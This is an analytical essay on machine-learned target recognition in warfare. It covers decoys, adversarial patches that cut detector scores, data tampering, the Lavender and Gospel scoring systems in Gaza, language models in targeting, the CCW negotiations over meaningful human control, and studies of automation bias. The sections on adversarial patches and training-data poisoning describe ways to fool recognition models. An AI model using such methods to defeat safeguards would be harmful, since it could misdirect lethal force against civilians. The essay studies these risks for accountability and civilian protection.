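Armies built dummy tanks and mock airbases long before machine-learned detectors existed, and *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) suggests that AI-generated images could now serve some of the same purposes without a physical decoy. Physical decoys can also deceive software. In an American exercise in 2020, an algorithm searching satellite images identified an inflatable tank, and a Marine missile system struck it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the intended target, so the exercise succeeded, but in combat an enemy could use inflatables to draw such strikes away from real tanks.

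An adversarial pattern is different because it is designed to disturb a particular model's calculations and need not look like anything to a person. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns and tested them on and around cars under an overhead camera. In computer simulation, patterns beside the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by up to 86%. Outdoors, a pattern on the roof worked better, cutting the score by about two-thirds to four-fifths. A drop that large could easily push a vehicle's score below the cut-off.

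Woo and Lee used an old detector and assumed the attacker knew everything about it. An enemy would rarely know that much about a secret military model, unless it captured a munition intact or the manufacturer had started from a public model. An enemy might also tamper with the training images, and *AutoDetect* (2025) tests ways of detecting this on a small collection of military and civilian vehicles.

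Every copy of a model has the same errors. If an armed force loads one model into 1,000 munitions and the model misclassifies a certain type of grain trailer as a rocket launcher, any of the 1,000 may attack such trailers in similar conditions. Sending a second munition running the same model to confirm the target adds very little. Human spotters share training and prejudices, but they do not usually all make the same mistake about the same trailer.

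Buying from several suppliers reduces shared errors less than it seems to. Seven of the eight detector families that Liezenga and colleagues tested had been trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs, so they may share blind spots. The disagreements among the radar classifiers suggest that separate training does produce some variety. The one advantage of identical copies is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in all of them at once.

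### What an image does not show

Even a detector that never confused two objects would leave much undecided about whether a target is lawful. A detector trained to find soldiers will also find those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because they still look like soldiers, but the law protects them. A good image can show raised hands, but it often can't show whether someone lying still is wounded or taking aim, and from high above either may appear as a few bright pixels.

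Civilians are harder still, because their protection can depend on what they are doing at the time. A farmer may be targeted while firing a mortar for a militia in the morning, but the system gives the farmer's truck the same score then as it does when the farmer drives it to market that afternoon.

Aid workers may resemble an armed force all day, since they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, and store supplies in guarded compounds. Lawyers have looked to the emblems on these vehicles as a safeguard, but an analysis published by Just Security found that the emblems appear to be missing from military training sets, or that models treat them as background. Engineers could fix that by adding labelled examples, but an enemy could then paint the emblem on its own trucks to avoid attack.

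A building's use can change without much change in its appearance. In February 2026 a munition struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, next to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the American strike to what appears to be faulty historical data and calls that a human error, but says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the attack. Even a seeker that recognised the building perfectly would only have confirmed that it was the one on the target list.

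### Models that score people

Some targeting models try to infer who a person is from records of behaviour, without using images of weapons. The best-known is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers choose the score above which a person can become a target. Fortune (2024), citing reports based on Israeli intelligence sources, described a scale from 1 to 100. It said the training set consisted of phone data, photographs, communication patterns and social connections, and included data on some civil defence workers.

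Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabeled learning. Developers mark some people as known members of armed groups and leave everyone else unmarked. The model then picks out unmarked people who resemble the marked ones. An Israeli intelligence chief's book on such systems gives being in a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, as possible grounds for suspicion. But civilians in a war zone also change phones and addresses, and a suspect's relatives and neighbours may be in the same chat groups.

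A model that labels people as members of an armed group from their phone records is much harder to check than a vehicle detector. A tester can check whether a detected object is a tank by looking at the image. Phone records do not directly show membership, so testers have to compare the model's output with other intelligence, which may contain the same mistakes as the intelligence used to train the model. Even a correct label does not establish that someone is a lawful target, because some members of armed groups do civilian jobs.

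The Israeli military says Lavender is not a targeting system. In a statement reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. Whether this difference is real depends on how officers use its output.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* repeats a media report that the military regarded a misidentification rate of about 10% as tolerable. That could mean that one in ten people on the list was wrongly included, which is a precision of 90%. It could also mean that the model wrongly flagged one in ten civilians. In a population of 10,000 with 200 real members, it would then flag 980 civilians and at most 200 members. A published error rate for any such system is close to useless unless readers know which group it is a percentage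 of.

### General-purpose models

Armed forces now also use large language models, which produce text and often accept images, in planning. benvanroo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's Claude was part of the American Maven targeting system and that planners used it for strikes on Iran. Such a model can summarise reports or suggest priorities without having learned a fixed list of target classes. That makes it more flexible than a detector but harder to test, because there may be no score to apply a cut-off to. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that these models can give wrong answers that sound certain, and that existing tests reveal little about how they perform in a hurried military headquarters.

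*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) simulated drone defence and had three small commercial models judge from photographs whether approaching drones were hostile. Each model misjudged a civilian camera drone at least once. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited a harmless quadcopter's propeller guards as a reason to consider it hostile, although such guards mostly protect bystanders. Because the explanation reads well, the error could be harder to catch than if the model had given only a number.

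Stronger models make better targeting decisions. In examples from *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a near-frontier model recognised civilian camera drones and advised against using defenders on them, while a low-cost model sent defenders to intercept them. The examples cover only a handful of pictures in a simulation, but the difference matters because a weapon without a data link will probably have to carry a small model.

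### Where learned recognition does better

Learned recognition has clear advantages over the methods it replaces. Older infrared software detects small targets with hand-designed filters, such as those that find a bright spot against a darker background. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that these filters perform poorly in complex, changing scenes and that learned models generalise better, although differences between infrared images and a shortage of training data still limit them. A missile that can tell a tank from a burning car is at least as safe for civilians as one that homes on anything hot.

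General image models have also become good at identifying military vehicles. Without any training on the task, the largest model that van Woerden and colleagues tested chose the right vehicle type out of 18 in 88.5% of clear pictures. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. Most people could not tell a T-62 tank from a T-72, though the study did not compare the models with trained analysts.

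Targeting software has rarely been compared with trained people, and it does not always do better. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%, and Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Even a less accurate system can be useful, because it can search more images than any staff could and does not get tired. Target data that took more than twelve hours to reach the missile crew in the 2020 exercise now takes less than a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. Speed helps against a launcher that is about to move, but it also leaves less time to notice a mistake, such as a grain trailer identified as a launcher.

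The most promising use may be to prevent attacks. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from an American research organisation, uses several thousand real incidents to examine which of the problems behind them AI could help solve. For example, a detector could monitor the target area and warn the crew when a person walks into view. Its users could set a very low cut-off, because a false alarm would cause a delay or a missed opportunity rather than a death. The ready-made detectors of Liezenga and colleagues also did best at finding people who appear large in the image, with scores of at least 58 under the strict rule. The same detectors would miss many people seen from a drone high overhead, because they appear small, and a crew that had come to rely on the warning might take silence to mean that the area was clear.

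## What meaningful human control requires

A person who launches a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise targets usually cannot say why it will attack one vehicle and ignore the next. Many governments and campaigners still want that person to stay in control of the attack. They usually call for "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have never adopted that phrase. In September 2026 they agreed on more cautious wording after a week of lengthy argument over whether "control" or "human judgement" should come first.

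### From a slogan to a checklist

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons. In 2013, when the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control, the group published a paper in which it asked what the promise meant. It wanted states to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Simply pressing a button whenever a computer prompts it would not count as meaningful control.

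Later that year Article 36 split the demand into information, action and accountability. The people behind an attack need to know the target's surroundings, the weapon's likely effects and why the system proposed a specific object. Someone has to start the attack with a deliberate act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter because a commander could otherwise describe a month of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack and cover them all with a single decision. By 2024, in its *Comments on 26 July rolling text*, the group Article 36 was asking states not to permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. It also backed draft wording that treated a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation.

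Horowitz wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) with Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09 in 2012. They took a different approach, starting from existing weapons. Bomber crews in the Second World War had little idea where a particular bomb would land, and a standard that most weapons in history would fail does not help anyone decide what is new about autonomous ones. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that there should be proper design, testing and training.

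The two lists give different results for machine-learned targeting, although they look alike. Article 36 wanted people to know why the system had proposed a specific object, but nobody may be able to explain that when the system uses a learned model. Horowitz and Scharre asked for enough information to judge lawfulness, which good test results could in principle supply.

### Tracking and tracing

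The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. A shoplifter who would put the item back on seeing a guard has this kind of control, while a sleepwalker does not.

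Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. One, which they call tracking, requires the system, including the people and procedures around the machine, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands, the reason for attacking is gone, so the weapon must abort the attack or someone must stop it.

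The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. On this theory, a person at a console is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A carefully limited weapon could meet both conditions with nobody watching it, while a system whose bored operator approves everything may fail both.

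A munition sent to hunt launchers in woodland might carry a learned recogniser. The commander wants to attack an object because it is a launcher, but the model responds to patterns that appeared with launchers in its training pictures. If most of those pictures showed launchers on muddy tracks, the model may partly rely on the mud. Engineers can test for this without understanding the model's internal workings. They can change the track but keep the launcher, or keep the track but replace the launcher with a timber lorry, and see which change alters the score. Enough of these tests provide decent evidence of tracking, meaning that the model responds to the commander's reason for attacking, but only for the differences that somebody thought to test.

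Some facts that bear on whether to attack, such as a surrender agreed by radio, do not show in an image, so even a highly accurate recogniser cannot respond to them. Other parts of the system have to, for instance a commander who chooses an area where such facts rarely arise. With learned recognition, whether the whole system tracks the relevant reasons therefore depends heavily on the limits that people set.

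Tracing can succeed even when nobody can state the model's rule. The handler of a search dog can't say exactly what the dog smells, but has watched it work for months and knows that it becomes unreliable in the heat. The handler therefore deserves blame for relying on it on a hot afternoon. A commander could know a recogniser in much the same way, given test results from similar places and weather.

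In practice, this knowledge is usually scattered among several people. An engineer knows the training images, a tester knows the error rates, and a local commander knows that farmers are harvesting this week. The tracing condition requires one person who understands enough of all three. If the software has just been updated and the commander has only the manufacturer's average error rate, nobody meets that condition.

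The theory is least helpful on questions of degree. A recogniser that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time both respond to reasons to some extent, and the two conditions do not settle how responsive a recogniser must be. An official who has to approve a weapon needs an answer to that question.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Tracing partly answers an older argument. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it, a problem Matthias called the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007 and concluded that armed forces should not use autonomous ones, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it. In Sparrow's view, the programmers cannot foresee what the weapon will attack, the commander did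 not make that decision, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

The argument is weaker when people know the error rate. A commander who expects one wrongful engagement for every 100 civilian vehicles, and sends the weapon over 100 of them, can foresee that it may well attack one, though not which one. Courts convict drivers who speed past a school and hit a child, whether or not they knew which child they would hit. So the gap narrows as testing improves, but it remains wide when nobody knew about a fault or could reasonably have found it.

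The accountability gap is also wider in criminal law, because many war crimes require intent or knowledge. In a United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, Sri Lanka's delegate warned that it would become exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure if control were reduced to a technical exercise. A state's responsibility is easier to establish, because the state is responsible for its armed forces' violations regardless of what any individual knew.

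Governments draw different conclusions from this. In den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that some states want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That goes too far as a claim about law, because states can declare people responsible. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS did much the same by providing that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines. But such a provision does not give a commander the means to prevent a wrongful attack, and punishing someone who lacked those means looks more like scapegoating than accountability. The campaigners' claim is more convincing as an argument that it is only fair to give control over an attack to whoever will be blamed for it.

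### What each wording gains its supporters

The term "meaningful human control" suits governments and groups that want prohibitions because it lets them argue that a particular weapon lacks the required control and so must not be used. The word "meaningful" also gives an inspector grounds to ask what the operator understood. Armed forces dislike the term because it exposes them to this kind of scrutiny, and a critic could always claim that more control would have been more meaningful.

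The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgment entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests continued influence over the weapon afterward. "Appropriate" lets the level of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, so the United States remains free to develop weapons like the air-to-air missile that Horowitz described, which nobody can overrule after launch. But the word also gives outsiders almost no way to show that a given level of judgment was too low.

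The phrase in the UN drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a compromise. States that wanted human control kept the word "control", while the others got "judgement" and the qualifier "context-appropriate", which lets the requirement vary. Human Rights Watch (2025) treated the phrase as a concept related to meaningful human control. Belgium's delegate pointed out that it was already a concession from the "meaningful human control" that many delegations had started with. UNODA's list of side events for the September session included one on the retreat from "meaningful".

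States then weakened the wording further by changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Türkiye addressed the new wording on the day of adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel had argued that the earlier phrase, read as a single concept, suggests that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. The United Kingdom also supported the reversal because armed forces use many controls other than a person's direct actions, including rules, procedures and technical restrictions.

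Pakistan's delegate objected that the new word order leaves "control" without the word "human", so it could be read as control by the machine. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains the same request for "human" to modify both nouns. Norway considered the earlier wording already a major concession and was very sceptical of reversing it, but was willing to consider the change if the package as a whole kept the essence of human control.

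The order probably matters less than the next sentence of the chair's proposal, under which humans exercise control "directly or indirectly". This addresses Pakistan's worry by making clear who is in control. It also gives Israel and the United States much of what they wanted, since a person can exercise indirect control entirely before launch.

### The measures in paragraph 36

Paragraph 36 lists measures for putting control and human judgement into practice. Delegates could not agree whether the measures were mandatory or optional. The ICRC considered every measure a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Israel and Australia wanted the measures treated as examples to choose from as circumstances required. The United States took a position in between, naming three measures as always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected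 effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Norway praised the chair's opening words for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but this compromise does not tell weapons designers which measures they must apply.

Responsible command means that the decision to use the weapon is made by someone who has authority and whose superiors can discipline them. The December 2025 draft added that a human must assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. China objected that "responsible" is subjective. For a machine-learned target recogniser, the assessment probably matters more than the chain of command, since every officer in the chain may lack the same test results.

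The draft also required those responsible to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, mainly through limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks. China wanted to keep only the limit on target type. Here the United States asked for firmer wording than the chair's. Its delegate said it was not enough that people "can" limit the effects, because the law requires them to do so whenever the rules on attacks make it necessary. The chair had by then removed the separate reference to the number of engagements, on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the cut, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference restored.

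Another measure would have barred a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. It would have stopped the munition in the woods from extending its search into the next valley, or from adding fuel trucks to its target profile because launchers often park beside them. The measure mattered especially for learned software because whatever the commander understood about the system at launch would have stayed true. Belgium wanted changes to be approved by someone operating the system, not by an employee of the manufacturer. Israel replied that updates can lawfully happen within limits set in advance, and the United States said the measure raised both practical and legal problems.

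The limit on a system's changes to its mission parameters seems to have disappeared on the last night. Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of the measure, subparagraph 36(d), on the afternoon of 4 September, and the group adopted the report early the next morning, with the clock officially stopped. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France's delegate listed such limits among the missing elements. A state can therefore no longer cite an agreed measure against a weapon that changes its own task, although the general rules on attacks still apply.

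The last measure concerns deactivation. The December draft called for a way to deactivate the weapon in good time, or a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. The United States preferred to require this, as far as feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose, a test taken from the CCW's protocol on mines. This test is reasonable for a munition that has run out of targets, but it does little about one that is circling with a target list an hour out of date, because its owner can say it still has a purpose.

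### What the final text lost

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists more deletions: ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, and references to design and development. It attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

The last four properties bear directly on whether anyone can understand a learned recogniser. Stop Killer Robots had argued that people cannot adequately understand a system's effects without them. Some states thought the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, according to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript of 3 September. The remaining requirement, as the chair later described it, is that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. This is close to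 the tracing condition but omits the properties that would help an outsider check it.

Brazil also regretted the loss of the December draft's prohibition on using any LAWS whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Its delegate said the final version falls short of recognising that obligation. The drafters had already removed a restriction limiting targets to military objects before the September session, and the ICRC failed to secure a stricter version that would have allowed only objectives that are military by nature.

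Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now refers only to IHL instead of international law as a whole. This may slightly overstate the change, because the chair and Brazil both described the adopted standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, which Norway understood to include human rights law where it applies in war. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France listed responsible command, limits on use or deactivation among the losses, so these measures probably remain in some form.

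### What a limit on area achieves

Some simple arithmetic shows why the limits matter. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks any one protected object that it examines, *d* the number of such objects per square kilometre, and *A* the area it searches. It examines *dA* objects. The chance that it spares one of them is 1 − *p*, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it spares all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *dA* times. So:

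chance of at least one wrongful engagement = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*dA*)

The figures below are illustrative, with *p* at 1% throughout.

| Mission | Protected objects examined | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² of farmland, 2 objects per km² | 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 5 km² of the same farmland | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The same 5 km², with a road that brings in 60 more vehicles during the mission | 70 | 51% | 0.7 |
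| 5 km² of a town, 40 objects per km² | 200 | 87% | 2 |
| Ten munitions, each with its own 5 km² of farmland | 100 | 63% | 1 |

Cutting the area from 50 to 5 square kilometres lowers the risk about as much as a recogniser with a tenth of the errors would, and a commander can do it in a minute. The other rows show that this gain is easily lost. Where there is a road, duration matters as well as area. An area limit that is sensible in farmland achieves little in a town, and a limit on each munition does not restrict how many an army may launch. Rules therefore need to cover the whole operation, and a single area limit for every place would make little sense.

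A commander can also work backwards from a tolerable risk. To keep that risk below 5% in this farmland, the search area has to be smaller than about 2.6 square kilometres. But a smaller search is less likely to cover the target. If the launcher could be anywhere in the 50 square kilometres, a 5-square-kilometre search has a one-in-ten chance of covering it. Tight limits therefore suit a force that already knows roughly where its target is, so people have to do more of the searching before they launch a weapon.

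The formula fails when errors have a common cause. Suppose the recogniser makes no mistakes in dry weather but wrongly attacks 10% of protected vehicles in snow, and it snows one day in ten. Its average error rate is still 1%. On a randomly chosen day, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement over 50 square kilometres is now about 10%, not 63%. But when it snows, the weapon wrongly attacks about ten vehicles, if it has enough munitions. Reducing the area to 5 square kilometres lowers the chance only to 6.5%, but it still cuts the average number of vehicles wrongly attacked to a tenth.

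A commander who can see the snow should use the 10% rate, and then even the small area carries a 65% chance. A shared cause that nobody has noticed, such as a new type of grain trailer in one district, is worse. A cap on the number of engagements gives protection in that case that the formula does not capture, because it stops the attacks after the first few, whatever caused them. Norway suggested limiting how many attacks a system could make before someone had to authorise more. If that person checks the results first, they might notice the trailers. The chair's deletion of the separate reference is therefore a greater loss than it appears.

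### Too vague, too late or nothing new

The law of war already relies on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which weakens the common criticism that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. Ukraine's delegate observed that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided that states understand the consequences, and cited the standard of the reasonable military commander, which an international tribunal developed from actual cases. This reply is only partly convincing, because judges give such standards their content by ruling on cases, and few attacks by secret weapons will ever reach a judge. Measures such as those in paragraph 36 help, but they do not fix a maximum area or period, as the ICRC noted, so "limited duration" could mean twenty minutes or a month.

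Another objection is that a rule need not require human control during an attack, because people can exercise it beforehand. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell once they have fired it, yet nobody thinks they lack control. Singapore's delegate added that an air-defence crew may have only seconds, too little time to intervene sensibly. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's software might still be able to abort an attack when the crew no longer could.

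Norway replied that one judgement before activation is only sometimes enough, because the law requires constant care and a fresh assessment when circumstances change. It wanted people to be able to act on a judgement whenever the law required them to make one, but it did not ask for continuous control. Pakistan identified a gap between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, the ability to act. A commander may take every care over a weapon that nobody can stop. The United States partly conceded the point by proposing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible.

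These positions are closer than they sound. A shell lands within a minute or two, so the situation has little time to change after the crew decides to fire. A munition that loiters for six hours may attack in a village that was empty at launch but has since filled with people. Control in advance is good enough for as long as the facts behind the decision are likely to hold, so a force that cannot recall its weapon should give it less time to operate.

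Several governments also say that the concept adds nothing to IHL. Australia and Israel treat control and judgement as means of complying with the law rather than as separate obligations, and Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new standard. The ICRC largely agrees that the requirement comes from existing law. It argues that IHL rules already imply that people must control a weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself directly.

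Even so, a requirement can follow from existing law and still be worth writing down. The rules on attacks state what result an attacker has to reach, but not how to reach it with a machine that picks the target later. Belgium's delegate said the text's value lay in that detail. Under Israel's proposed wording, which lacks it, people would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use of the weapon complied with IHL. A commander who launched a poorly tested munition over a busy road and happened to hit only tanks could then claim to have been in control.

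## Whether a person's approval is real control

With decision-support software, the main safeguard is that a person approves each target before anyone attacks it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. It also describes how an American army corps used the Maven system to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This saves a lot of labor, but it also removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

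Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have paid little attention to these systems because they wrongly assume the software leaves humans in control. How much control an approval step provides depends on how many of the software's wrong target nominations the reviewers reject.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, information that does not come from the software, the authority to refuse, and knowledge of how the system fails. If any one of these is missing, the reviewer's approval can provide almost no control. An officer who has an hour but sees only the software's summary can check little more than whether the summary makes sense. An officer with excellent information may still approve a doubtful target if refusals bring a reprimand.

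A reviewer who knows how the software typically fails knows where to look. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb. An internal Israeli intelligence audit found that the software could not distinguish these coded conversations from conversations about fruit. An analyst who knows this will read the transcript before accepting a nomination based on it.

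The classic failures of a supervised weapon came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries with human crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

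People can also go wrong by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

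### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest early experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, described as an AI or a human analyst, offered an answer, and participants could change their own. The teammate's answers were right or wrong at random.

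Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed about 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. But these figures include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

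In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

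The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the other group, but the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Training may explain the difference, though the study cannot prove that. The cadets were no better at accepting correct AI advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

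Serving Israeli military personnel were also sceptical of information from software. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

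The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to computers, but weaker evidence that they make good reviewers, because a person who distrusts the software can still misjudge which target nominations to refuse.

An Australian experiment came closer to measuring whether people make the right decision. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets filmed scenes through the sight of a remotely operated gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

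Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one series of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the approaching person held a camera rather than a rifle, and accurate labels did not significantly help. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the fuller report, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

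That limit matters because the West Point and Australian participants could look at the wing or the rifle, but an officer reviewing phone records cannot check membership by eye. Research outside the armed forces suggests that people do worse when they cannot easily check an answer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court judgments with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 questions on which confidence was low. On such questions, people who saw the AI's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

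Repetition probably makes automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A 12-minute survey with ten aircraft cannot reproduce the effect of approving dozens of mostly correct nominations every day for weeks.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed real case is Israel's use of two systems in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other objects that armed groups may be using. It draws on intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and its image-recognition tools can detect small changes in the ground that suggest a buried rocket launcher. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's account that a human analyst decides whether to pass on each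 recommendation. A senior officer then adds the approved ones to a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 in a single day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count nominated targets and do not show an equal increase in strikes.

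Lavender, which scores people, became more controversial because of what officers said about how its selections were reviewed. Six intelligence officers spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose report appears as AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

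On this account, the 10% error rate is a share of the people on the list, not of all civilians. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people at its peak, so about 3,700 would have been listed by mistake. The true number could have been higher. A senior officer identified as B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. The 90% accuracy found in the sample would probably have been too high for these people.

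B. also said that each review took about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man, for instance from the voice on the phone. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake. This check can catch the mistake if a Hamas member has given his phone to his wife, but not if he has given it to his brother. B. said the second kind of mistake was common.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its published response, it denies using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. Its directives may well require all this, but the officers were describing what happened in practice.

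Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post in December 2024 that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. The newspaper also found that senior officers had argued over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. The New York Times reported the same month, after interviewing more than 100 people, that the army had relaxed its protections for civilians and struck targets on less intelligence than before, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. Country News reported that more than 25 of those people had helped select or vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its methods remained lawful.

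The documentary *Naza*, which won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, adds testimony from soldiers, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. The film is not fully independent of the +972 report, because its co-director, Yuval Abraham, also wrote the report.

The 20-second figure is less certain. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the reports of decisions made within seconds are likely incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. No outsider has audited the 10% figure either, and RUSI notes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

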